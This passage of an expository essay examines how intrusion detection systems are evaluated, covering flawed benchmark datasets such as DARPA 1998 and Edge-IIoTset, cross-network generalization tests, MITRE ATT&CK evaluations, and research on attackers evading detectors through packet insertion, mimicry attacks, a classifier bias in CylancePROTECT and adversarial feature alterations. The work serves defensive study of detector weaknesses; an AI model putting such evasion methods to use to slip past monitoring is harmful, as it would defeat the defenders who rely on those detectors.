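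The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated average data rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four training days, for a site with supposedly hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, a system that raised ten a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise 100 a day in that building. At the university's engineering school, which carried about 10 megabits per second, it would raise 2,000 a day. Heavy traffic can also cause a detector to miss attacks. McHugh cites an earlier test at the University of California at Davis in which an overloaded detector lost 42% of the data it was meant to examine.

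He had a similar complaint about the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attacks in practice. An overall detection rate depends heavily on this mix. An imaginary detector with the best rate from each row of the table above, counting user-to-root as 65% and remote-to-local as 35%, would detect 64% of the 120 attacks in the test. If 90% of the attacks were probes and the other three kinds shared the rest equally, it would detect 93%.

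McHugh also noticed that most of the attacks hit a few machines, with 45 aimed at a single computer. A group could have reduced its false alarms by setting its system to monitor only those machines. The rules seemed to allow this, though he did not accuse any group of doing it.

McHugh's last group of objections concerns scoring. The false alarm percentage should be the number of false alarms divided by the number of decisions the detector made. A detector that judges single packets makes far more decisions than one that judges whole sessions, so dividing both detectors' false alarms by the number of sessions is unfair. Counting false alarms per day avoids this problem, but the result depends on the volume of traffic as well as the quality of the detector. The testers also wanted graded scores so that they could draw smooth curves, and someone suggested that a system halfway through matching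 a pattern could report an attack with 50% confidence. McHugh objected that this amounts to recognising "acbd" as "abcd" with 50% confidence. A half-match can't be converted into a probability of attack unless someone has measured how often half-matches turn out to be attacks.

These objections weaken the false alarm rates more than they weaken the comparison between old and new attacks. The testers hid both kinds of attack in the same artificial traffic and ran the same systems on them, so the traffic is unlikely to explain a drop from 72% to 19%. But the 19% doesn't predict how many future attacks the systems would detect, because the testers chose which new attacks to write.

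Whatever was wrong with the data carried over into the work of many later researchers. By the time of the 1999 report, more than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 recordings, and a data-mining conference had used a processed portion for a contest with 24 entrants.

### Sommer and Paxson on machine learning

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why hardly any working networks used machine learning to detect intrusions, even though researchers had built so many anomaly detectors. People instead ran Snort, a program that relies mainly on signatures. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks machine learning does well, such as recognizing printed characters, recommending products or filtering spam.

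Those tasks are classification problems. The developer of a spam filter has plenty of examples of both spam and wanted mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and must assume that everything else is suspect, which Sommer and Paxson call the closed world assumption. They think this can work if the profile of normal activity is very precise or if mistakes have minor consequences. The consequences are minor when a shop recommends the wrong book, but more serious when a SOC makes a mistake.

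A precise profile is difficult because network traffic is so varied. One might hope that the fluctuations would average out over longer periods, but Sommer and Paxson point to measurements of office network traffic from 1989 in which they did not. The traffic looked about equally bursty whether the researchers counted packets per hundredth of a second or per 100 seconds. If successive counts were independent, the variance of an average over m of them would shrink as 1/m. In self-similar traffic, which is the name for this pattern, it shrinks only as

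1/mᵇ, with b between 0 and 1

Averaging 10,000 independent counts cuts the typical fluctuation (the standard deviation) by a factor of 100. If the variance of an average of n counts instead falls as n^−b, with b = 0.4 for example, the standard deviation falls by a factor of only about six. A detector designed for smooth hourly totals will therefore raise alerts on harmless bursts.

When a system correctly reports unusual activity, such as the payroll clerk's midnight login, an analyst must still find out what it means. Training data are also scarce, because of the same privacy concerns that forced Lincoln Laboratory to simulate an air force base's network traffic. Sommer and Paxson add that such systems are difficult to evaluate and that attackers may mislead them.

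Their argument applies most directly to detectors that learn only what is normal. Classifiers trained on labelled attacks don't need the closed world assumption, and developers have reported excellent results with them. Those results raise the question of what the classifiers learned.

### Perfect scores from a spelling difference

Scores above 99% are common in this literature. *From Detection to Response* (2026), for example, reports 99.84% accuracy on a public dataset from 2018. It also presents a false alarm rate below 5% as protection against overloading analysts. At Axelsson's site, with a million records a day, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms daily.

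Several groups have audited the datasets behind such figures. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, reviews the main ones. Engelen and colleagues (2021) retraced the construction of CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of simulated traffic and attacks, and found faults in the labels and traffic serious enough to change published conclusions. Flood and colleagues (2024) examined seven highly cited datasets by hand and described six recurring design flaws, including wrong labels and features that predict the label for reasons unrelated to how the attack works. Arp and colleagues (2022) surveyed thirty papers from leading security venues and catalogued pitfalls in their methods, including spurious correlations, unsuitable baselines, and data snooping, in which developers build a detector using information they would not have in practice.

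Data leakage means that a dataset contains information that gives away the answer but would be missing in real use. Galal found an extreme case in Edge-IIoTset, a popular dataset of traffic from industrial sensors and controllers. Many packets lack certain fields, and the dataset marks a missing field with a zero. Its creators processed the harmless and attack recordings separately, and the zero was written as "0" in the harmless files and "0.0" in the attack files.

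Under the dataset's instructions, researchers treat seven columns as categories, which makes "0" and "0.0" different values. A classifier then needs only one rule, that a record is an attack if the missing field reads "0.0". Galal showed that any one of four columns could separate attacks from harmless traffic with an accuracy of 1.0000. The rule would be useless on a live network, where the same program would process all the traffic and write every zero the same way.

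Galal then trained six standard classifiers according to the instructions. Five scored exactly 1.0000 in every repetition, and the sixth scored 0.99998. One of the five was naive Bayes, a simple method that Galal had included as a check. If a crude classifier achieves a perfect score, the data are probably giving away the answer. After he corrected the preparation of the data, the six scored between 0.70 and 0.95 on macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate:

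F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Naive Bayes fell furthest, from 1.00 to 0.70.

The spelling difference can't account for the whole fall, because Galal also removed duplicate records, some of which would otherwise have appeared in both the training and the test data, and replaced long text strings with general properties such as their length. His preprint also doesn't show how many published results depended on the flaw. He cites scores of 99.27% and 99.94% on the dataset, slightly lower than his own classifiers achieved with the leak. The flaw is easy to confirm, but he suggests it went unreported because common data-analysis software reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number, so anyone who inspects the columns in the ordinary way sees nothing wrong.

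The problems extend beyond network traffic. For *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight leading detectors that trace which programs started which others and which files they touched. Earlier studies had reported near-perfect detection with such systems. Bilot and colleagues identified nine shortcomings and judged the systems unfit for practical deployment. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes severe problems in a few intrusion datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle, including doubts about where the data came from.

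### New attacks and other networks

A more demanding test removes every example of one type of attack from the training data and then checks whether the classifier detects it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which uses this method on a corrected version of CICIDS2017, reports results consistent with earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues, who found that detectors caught most unseen types but failed on some whose features differed markedly from those of the training attacks. Results were worse in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), where three detectors for industrial control systems were largely unable to find unknown attacks, and most of the attacks they did detect overlapped with ones in the training data.

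The two findings are compatible if a classifier detects a new attack to the extent that it resembles an old one. The DARPA results fit this explanation. In 1998 the best systems caught new probes because they resembled old ones, but they missed almost all the new remote-to-local attacks, which used different services and mechanisms. A detection rate for "unseen attacks" therefore depends on which attacks the tester held back.

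In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) tested classifiers on unseen attacks in two settings and used two methods to examine how the dimensionality of the data (roughly, the number of features) affects the result. They call the field's near-perfect scores an "illusion of model efficacy", because high performance on familiar attacks loses much of its value when the attacks are new. They attribute part of the problem to structural weaknesses in how researchers build and evaluate these systems, and propose seven criteria for better evaluation.

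Moving a detector to another network is a separate test because the harmless traffic changes as well as the attacks. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small classifiers on Edge-IIoTset and ran them without retraining on two other collections of industrial and device traffic, Gotham and WUSTL. They used sixteen simple features describing the protocol, four control flags and the ports, and left out the columns in which Galal found the leak. Ports are the numbers that identify the service at each end of a connection. Engelen and colleagues had shown that the destination port alone could give high accuracy on a standard dataset, so Hakim and colleagues sorted ports into four broad groups to weaken that shortcut.

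The table gives F1 scores for the attack class. The last row gives the calculated score of a detector that flags every record, which therefore has a precision equal to the share of attacks in the data.

| Detector | Home network | Gotham | WUSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Simple neural network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
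| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On the WUSTL dataset, all four trained classifiers did worse than a detector that flags every record. The decision tree detected 98% of the attacks but, judging by its published figures, also flagged about 99% of the harmless records. On the Gotham dataset, only two of the four clearly beat the detector that flags everything.

Part of the fall comes from the base rate, because precision drops when attacks are rarer. About half the records in the home test were attacks, compared with 11% on Gotham and 7% on WUSTL. But the effect is small. At a base rate of 7%, the decision tree's detection and false alarm rates from the home network would still give an F1 score of about 0.93.

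Much of the rest comes from the port groups. A missing destination port was one of the strongest signs of an attack in the training data, where it occurred in 40.5% of attack records, compared with 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL. Even with broader port groups, the classifiers still had a cruder version of the same shortcut.

Hakim and colleagues also report that the choice of sample can reverse which network looks harder for classifiers. On the samples they call balanced, every classifier did better on WUSTL than on Gotham. But their published accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. The reversal may therefore be due almost entirely to this difference.

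The test was harsh because the classifiers were tiny and WUSTL doesn't record the four control flags, so the researchers had to fill them in with zeros. Still, the same sixteen features were enough for a score of 0.97 when the classifiers were tested on the network they were trained on. The causes of failure are harder to separate in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), where a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, fell to 38% accuracy when trained on one public dataset and tested on another. The datasets had only seven features in common, so the classifier had less information in the cross-network test than in the tests on a single network.

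Galal's results suggest that a new sensor much like the old ones causes a detector little trouble, but a device that does a different job could make it useless. He left the harmless traffic of one farm device at a time out of training. When he left out soil moisture, water level or acidity sensors, every classifier except naive Bayes still scored at least 0.988 on balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless traffic left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. When he left out the controllers that operate pumps and valves, two of the six classifiers fell to about 0.5, including a random forest that had scored 0.9988 before.

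Retraining on local data can help, but unpredictably. The decision tree's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after retraining on 14,805 labelled records from Gotham. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records and then got worse with more, while the convolutional network never improved. Few companies have thousands of labelled records of attacks on their own network, so most may be unable to achieve even the better results.

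Claims of "generalization" therefore need checking. *From Detection to Response* uses the word for a system that scored 99.84% on one dataset and 95.30% on another, but the system's developers changed two parts of its training, the loss weighting and oversampling, for the second dataset. This shows that the same design can be trained for either network. A buyer who installs a detector trained elsewhere needs the test that Hakim and colleagues ran.

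### MITRE's evaluations of commercial products

The best-known public tests of commercial security software come from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques intruders use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates the methods of known attacker groups and records how products respond to each step.

A product may detect an attack by raising an alert that identifies the technique, or it may only log the activity as telemetry, where an analyst could find it later. Techzine describes how vendors exploited this difference. After one round, Palo Alto Networks was the only company to claim a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also advertised 100% coverage by counting telemetry as detection. The difference matters to the payroll company, because an intruder's login that is logged without an alert will be missed if nobody searches the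 logs.

In the 2022 round, SentinelOne reported 108 of 109 possible detections, while the average was around 75%. The steps of one scripted break-in are not independent attacks, so the rule of three does not apply to scores like these.

Test results also depend on the product's settings. After the 2024 round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned against trusting any claim of 100%, SecurityWeek reported. She said a vendor that makes such a claim is probably presenting only the favourable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a customer's network, or treating the exercise as a competition. A test that counts only detections rewards unrealistically sensitive settings because it ignores the false alarms they cause.

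MITRE has moved to correct this. According to SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared*, the updated framework used in 2025 focuses on protection and alert quality. In that round, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal hacking group, and Mustang Panda, a group backed by the Chinese state. The round included MITRE's first scenario with an intrusion into cloud services and its first test of whether products detect reconnaissance, the information-gathering before an attack.

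Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts 11 vendors taking part in the 2025 evaluations, down from 19 in 2024. CrowdStrike, Sophos, ESET and Trend Micro were among those that stayed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on 12 September.

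All three companies gave similar reasons for not taking part. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) said that it was giving priority to product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said that it was redirecting its engineering and testing staff. Preparing for the evaluations takes a lot of work, but Palo Alto Networks also had little room to improve its score, since its announcement said that it had achieved 100% detection in the previous two rounds. Buyers comparing the three products with their rivals have no 2025 result for them. The remaining companies chose to take part, so their average can't be treated as an average for the market.

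### What a fixed test can settle

A fixed test is most useful when it finds a failure, because one miss is enough to prove a gap in coverage, even if the attacks aren't a representative sample. Lincoln Laboratory's analysts could trace a missed attack to a protocol that the system didn't monitor and tell the developers what to add. They examined the Windows NT attacks in this way and concluded that signatures written for the purpose could have detected all but two of the attack types from the available logs, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day.

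Comparing two detectors on the same attacks is also reasonable, provided the comparison uses the attacks on which they disagree. Suppose that detectors A and B face 120 attacks. Both catch 80 and both miss 25, A alone catches 12, and B alone catches 3. A's detection rate is 77% and B's is 69%. Hakim and colleagues use McNemar's test for comparisons of this kind. With b for the attacks that only A catches and c for those that only B catches, it calculates

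χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is 64/15, or about 4.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But if A's 12 extra catches were variants of a single attack, they would count as little more than one piece of evidence, and B might be the better product.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Hakim and colleagues compared four classifiers on their home network and found significant differences between three of the six pairs, although all four had F1 scores of 0.97. With about 60,000 test records, even tiny differences were detectable. A buyer who chose the best classifier would have gained almost nothing on that network, and on WUSTL would have done better by flagging every record.

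The ranking may also change if the attacks are different. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in software that picks out words in recorded speech. Shared test collections were common in that field long before intrusion detection had any. Moshier found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because a different collection changed the outcome. The results became stable only after the researchers greatly enlarged the collection.

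Testing A on more attacks of more kinds would make its 77% figure more reliable, and testing it on several networks would show how well the figure holds on other networks. Neither would show how A performs against intruders who adapt to it.

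## Experiments in which the attacker tries to evade detection

A fixed test measures a detector's average performance on the attacks the testers chose. An intruder who learns how the detector works needs only one attack that it misses. Suppose ten variants of an attack would all achieve the intruder's purpose and a detector catches nine. A test with all ten gives a detection rate of 90%, and an intruder who picks a variant at random has a 90% chance of being caught. An intruder who knows which variant gets through will use it every time, so the detection rate drops to zero even though the detector hasn't changed.

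With d(a) for the probability that the detector catches attack a, the two situations are:

- fixed test: the average of d(a) over the attacks in the test
- informed intruder: the smallest d(a) among all attacks that the intruder can carry out and that still work

How close an intruder gets to the minimum depends on the feedback they can get. An intruder who owns a copy of the product can try all ten variants without alerting the target, but one who has to test them on the target's network, in random order, will set off four or five alerts on average before finding the one that works. Intruders can also switch off security software or plant text to mislead a language model, but the experiments below concern detectors that are running and reading ordinary telemetry.

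### Two readings of the same traffic

A network detector copies passing packets and infers what they will do on the computers that receive them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that this inference can be wrong even if the detector's signatures are perfect. The detector is usually a different machine at a different point on the network, so a packet that reaches it may never reach the target. Operating systems differ in which faulty packets they accept. A computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally process, and the detector can't see from the traffic that this has happened.

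An attacker can exploit differences between the packets a detector accepts and those its target accepts. If the detector accepts packets that the target discards, the attacker can add meaningless ones to break up the pattern that the signature matches. The target ignores them and carries out the attack. Ptacek and Newsham call this "insertion". If the target accepts packets that the detector discards, the detector misses part of the attack. They call this "evasion", although the word usually covers both cases.

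An attacker may try to crash the detector or exhaust its memory. A passive monitor "fails open", meaning traffic keeps flowing when it stops. A good firewall fails closed and cuts off the network, which is inconvenient but leaves no unguarded period.

Ptacek and Newsham tried all three kinds of attack on four of the most popular commercial products of the time. Every product was vulnerable to every kind, and insertion weaknesses were the most common. They concluded that nobody could fully trust network intrusion detection until developers fundamentally redesigned it. The four products are now obsolete, so the result gives no failure rate for current ones. The cause of these weaknesses remains wherever a detector has to guess from outside how another machine will interpret its traffic. Software on the target has an advantage because the operating system can report what actually happened.

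They also warned about automatic responses. An attacker who can make a detector report an attack that never reached anyone may be able to make it block legitimate users. The same flaw can therefore cause both missed attacks and harmful responses.

### Imitating normal behaviour

Anomaly detectors have a different weakness, because an intruder can learn what they treat as normal and try to imitate it. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised as normal activity. The paper studied detectors that run on individual computers. Many such detectors record a program's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or start another program, and raise an alert when the sequence departs from the program's usual pattern.

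Let N be the set of behaviours that the detector accepts as normal and G the set of behaviours that would achieve the intruder's goal. Mimicry is possible whenever

N ∩ G ≠ ∅

that is, whenever at least one behaviour belongs to both sets. The defender can shrink N by demanding a closer match to past behaviour, but harmless activity that the software has not seen before will then fall outside it and raise false alarms. Adding new kinds of telemetry is better, because an intruder then has to look normal in several respects at once.

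Wagner and Soto developed a framework for judging how well a detector withstands mimicry attacks. They used it to break one published detector and worked through an attack on an actual implementation, but these results don't show that every detector can be broken.

Mimicry also has limits. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a program must first seize control of it, and has less freedom to imitate normal behaviour until then. If this stage is long or unusual, it can raise an alert even if everything afterwards looks innocent. The thief with the payroll clerk's password skips this stage, and he stays inside N as long as he keeps to her usual hours and files. He runs into difficulty later if he needs to do something she never does, such as changing the bank details of 200 employees.

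### What a classifier learns to favour

A trained classifier may associate some features with harmless examples so strongly that those features outweigh everything else. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reported a weakness of this kind in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a classifier. The firm's researchers found that the product had a strong tendency to classify files resembling one video game as harmless. When they gave malicious files some of the game's characteristics, the product classified most of them as harmless too.

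Cylance, the vendor, replied that this was not a universal bypass. It said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances, and that the company was fixing the fault. The two accounts are compatible, since a customer's other protections might still have stopped the malware. But the bias was systematic, so the same technique worked for many unrelated malicious files. The researchers could also study the product on their own computers, where failed attempts carried no risk.

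Other attacks combine small changes to many features, which can add up without any single overwhelming bias. A simple classifier might multiply each of 30 features by a weight of plus or minus 0.2, add the results, and raise an alert if the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.11. An input altered to mislead a classifier is called an adversarial example. The direction in which to shift each feature comes from the gradient, which measures how the total changes with each feature.

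Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the classifier completely and can calculate its gradient. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute classifier, find changes to the input that mislead it, and try the same changes on the real detector. This often works because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, a property called transferability.

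### Changing the table and changing the attack

In most experiments of this kind on network detectors, the experimenters edit numbers that the detector has already calculated for each connection, such as its duration and average packet size. An intruder can't edit those numbers directly and can only change his traffic or malware, from which the detector calculates new ones.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. An attack in "feature space" changes the numbers, while one in "problem space" changes the real object. Write z for the original attack, z′ for the altered one and φ for the calculation that turns either into features. If δ is the change in the features that would mislead the classifier, a real alteration usually produces

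φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η stands for side effects that the attacker did not want. Suppose the payroll thief slows a download to make its data rate look ordinary. The connection now lasts longer, and its duration may look suspicious instead. Side effects can help the attacker or hinder him.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a problem-space attack to exist and described two ways to search for one. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker finds the change in features that would work best, then looks for a real alteration that produces nearly that change. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with alterations that keep the attack working and checks which of them lower the detector's score.

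Feature-space experiments, which edit rows of data rather than the traffic itself, measure how sensitive a classifier is to those edits, not how often an intruder would succeed. They can overstate the danger because many edited rows correspond to no possible traffic. They can also understate it because experimenters usually make only tiny changes, a convention from research on images, where the altered picture has to look the same to a person. Intruders can change their traffic as much as they like, provided the attack still works.

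### A near-perfect forest that collapsed

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether the most accurate classifier is also the hardest to mislead. They used 1.23 million records of traffic among internet-connected devices, with eleven types of attack and 30 features, and kept a fifth of the records for testing. They compared a random forest, a recurrent neural network and a second neural network that they call convolutional but describe as six ordinary fully connected layers.

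The researchers then shifted the features of the test records by up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of a standard deviation. One method made the whole shift in a single step, and a stronger one refined it over 40 steps. The researchers had full knowledge of the neural networks. A random forest has no gradient to calculate, so they attacked it with the records altered to mislead the "convolutional" network. The table gives accuracy at the smallest and largest shifts.

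| Alteration | "Convolutional" network | Recurrent network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01, one step | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 0.01, 40 steps | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.1, one step | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.1, 40 steps | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest had the best score on unaltered records and the worst after the smallest alteration. Harmless traffic made up 26.9% of the test, so a program that labelled every record harmless would have matched the forest's accuracy after that alteration. All three classifiers performed about equally badly at the largest alteration and with the stronger method.

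Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed thresholds in a forest's trees. Each tree compares features with these thresholds, so a tiny change can push a record across one and reverse the decision. The neural networks' scores change more smoothly. This explanation is plausible, but there is another possibility. The features included the time of each record and an identifier for each connection. In a staged recording, where each attack runs at a set time, a forest could score almost perfectly by learning when the attacks ran. Other public datasets have similar leaks. If the recorded times had a standard deviation of one day, a shift of 0.01 would move a record by about 14 minutes, perhaps enough to take it outside the period of its attack.

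The damage also varied with the type of attack. Raj and colleagues report that the F1 score fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance but by only 0.04% for brute-force attacks, which try many passwords. They don't say which classifier or size of alteration produced either figure. As further evidence, they give a robustness score that was below 1.5 for several kinds of reconnaissance and above 8 for brute force. However, they calculated this score without a classifier, as the average distance between records of the same class. It therefore measures how varied the records are, and a varied class can still lie close to a classifier's decision boundary.

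Two features of the design limit how far the accuracy figures apply to a real network. The researchers altered the harmless records as well as the attacks, though an intruder has no reason to disguise other people's traffic. They also altered only the table of records, not the traffic itself. They describe the changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make, but concede in their list of limitations that the altered packets would be broken.

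### Eight attacks and fifteen classifiers

A larger comparison partly supports the finding about random forests but not the explanation. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) drew 6.3 million records from a collection that combines several public datasets and trained fifteen classifiers to separate attacks from normal traffic. She used eight methods to alter the attack records to mislead one classifier, a neural network that served as the substitute, then tested all fifteen on the altered records. For the other fourteen, this imitates an intruder who has never seen the detector.

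The average detection rate fell from 87% on unaltered attacks to 67% on a test set containing both kinds. That second figure understates the effect, because more than half of the attacks in the mixed set were unaltered. With 230,879 unaltered and 205,224 altered attacks, the detection rate r on the altered ones must satisfy

230,879 × 0.87 + 205,224 × r = 436,103 × 0.67

which gives r ≈ 0.44. About 56% of the altered attacks therefore passed as normal. Alatawi reports the same 56% in her results, but gives 41% in the abstract and conclusion. Her other published averages also fit the higher figure.

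The same calculation gives each classifier's detection rate on altered attacks. One can estimate the false alarm rates from the published scores on unaltered data.

| Classifier | Detection, unaltered attacks | Detection, altered attacks | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 98% | about 75% | about 6% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 91% | about 68% | about 1% |
| Random forest | 97% | about 29% | below 1% |
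| Substitute network | 92% | about 18% | about 2% |

The random forest again did badly. But LightGBM, which also combines decision trees with fixed thresholds, detected more altered attacks than any other classifier, so thresholds alone can't explain the collapse that Raj and colleagues saw. The type of network doesn't determine how well a classifier does either. The substitute did much worse than the multilayer perceptron, a similar network, mainly because Alatawi had designed the alterations to evade the substitute.

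LightGBM leads, but it also has by far the highest false alarm rate in the table. A detector that flags more of everything will also flag more altered attacks, so robustness can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate. Allowing for false alarms, the perceptron looks more impressive than LightGBM.

A buyer needs to know the detection rate that remains after evasion, because the size of the fall can mislead too. Naive Bayes lost only six percentage points of detection on the mixed set, the smallest loss of the fifteen, but it had detected just 54% of the unaltered attacks.

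Alatawi proposes a single "robustness index" to summarise such results. It is the average of balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and the share of altered attacks that are flagged. On her mixed test set, a program that flagged every record would score about 0.58 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.68 for the fifteen classifiers. Like the area under a ROC curve, the index leaves out the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error.

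The alteration methods varied in effectiveness as much as the classifiers did. The three most successful had median success rates between 82% and 88%, two others averaged 53% and 47%, and the rest succeeded less often. A vendor who tested a product against only one of the weaker methods could report that it was robust.

### Whether intruders could or would do this

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft dated 31 March and circulated for comment, argue that such experiments assume far too much. They reviewed research from 2022 onwards and listed what an attacker would need. An outsider can't reach the table of features and seldom knows which features the detector uses. A network detector sends its alerts to the defender, so the attacker gets no answer to learn from. Someone who had broken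 into the detector deeply enough to see its answers could simply use trial and error and would have no need of gradients.

The traffic itself also limits what an attacker can change. Some features, such as the protocol number, allow only certain values. Others depend on each other, so an attacker can't choose them separately, and some describe the target's replies. Changing a packet may make the target reject it or may remove the part that did the damage. elShehaby and Matrawy found that researchers seldom check whether their altered attacks would still do harm.

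They identified three approaches that might work in practice, and found a problem with each. An attacker could make random changes to the traffic without knowing anything about the detector, but such changes sometimes make an attack easier to detect. He could infer the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, but these signs also vary with network load, and a long period of observation might expose him. He could train a substitute on captured traffic, but the study they examined gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

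Companies can also hinder attackers by retraining their detectors regularly, which makes an attacker's knowledge out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this in their own experiment. They trained three classifiers on a public dataset from 2018, used full knowledge of the classifiers to calculate alterations to attacks, and applied the alterations immediately, after one daily retraining and after two. The new training data contained no altered attacks. When they used the single-step method against a simple neural network, its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.6% under the immediate attack and recovered to 93.8% after one retraining.

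They take this as evidence that retraining reduces the threat, and the improvement is large. The detection rates are less reassuring than the accuracy. This network missed almost nothing before the attack. It caught 51% of the altered attacks immediately and 88% a day later, so 12% of attacks altered using day-old knowledge still got past it. Against one of the stronger methods, detection was 90% after one day and 86% after two. A third classifier, a support vector machine, went from detecting no attacks back to its exact original scores. That is a surprisingly complete recovery for a simple model retrained partly on old data, and somebody should repeat the test.

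Alatawi's experiment provides more evidence against the claim that an attacker needs up-to-date knowledge of the model. Her alterations misled classifiers of quite different types, which the simulated attacker had never inspected. If alterations that mislead a neural network also mislead a random forest, there is no general reason to expect one day's retraining to defeat them. However, the attacker knew the features, used the same training data as the defender and edited the table directly. Her results therefore don't answer the other objections, and neither do those of Raj and colleagues, as their own remark about broken packets shows.

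A related objection is that "real attackers don't compute gradients", as Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, put it in a position paper cited by elShehaby and Matrawy. The group could not identify a real attacker who had used such calculations, and argues that simple methods work well enough. This evidence is limited, because an evasion that succeeds raises no alert and may never be noticed. Still, the argument is persuasive, since a patient intruder who has the clerk's password has little need to compute gradients.

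But attackers can also evade detection with simple methods. Ptacek and Newsham defeated four commercial products with real packets and no machine learning. Skylight Cyber misled a commercial classifier after finding one bias in it. elShehaby and Matrawy's claim covers only learned network detectors, not evasion in general as their title might suggest, and they say explicitly that attacks could still harm these detectors.

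Much of the disagreement comes down to two quantities, the share s of intruders who would try to evade a given detector and their success rate when they do. With Alatawi's average miss rates of 13% for unaltered attacks and 56% for altered ones, the overall miss rate would be

(1 − s) × 0.13 + s × 0.56

or about 15% if one intruder in 20 adapted and 35% if half did. Her 56% comes from an edited table, so the real figure could be much lower, and nobody has a reliable estimate of s. It may also differ between sites. A bank that a skilled group has singled out should assume a higher value than a small firm that mostly receives indiscriminate attacks.

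### Adversarial training and voting

Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them. An ensemble combines the predictions of several classifiers. Alatawi tested each defence and then a combination, with the following average results.

| Defence | Altered attacks that passed as normal | Balanced accuracy with altered attacks included |
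|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.79 |
| Ensembles | 52–60% | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 25% | 0.82 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 3% | 0.98 |

The ordinary ensembles let through about as many altered attacks as the average single classifier. Alatawi suggests that their members shared the same weaknesses, as two detectors that read the same incomplete logs would. Even when errors are independent, majority voting helps only if each classifier catches more than half of the attacks. If each of nine classifiers misses 30% of attacks, a majority misses only about 10%, but if each misses 85%, a majority misses more than 99%.

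Her results for individual methods fit this pattern. Two of the most successful methods fooled the ensembles 98% and 95% of the time, while two of the weakest succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time.

Adversarial training had nearly the opposite results. It cut the success rates of those two strong methods to 5% and 3%, but another method still succeeded 44% of the time, and a method that the ensembles had held to 9% succeeded 39% of the time. A defender who compared the two defences using only one attack method could easily choose the wrong one.

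The combined defence reduced the success rate of seven of the eight methods to zero, but the eighth still succeeded 27% of the time. However, Alatawi trained the defence on examples from the same eight methods she tested it on. She also built a second classifier, which correctly identified the method used to alter a record 97% of the time. The methods evidently leave recognisable traces in the data, and the defence may have learned to detect those traces rather than to resist alteration in general. She cautions that the result is not a universal guarantee.

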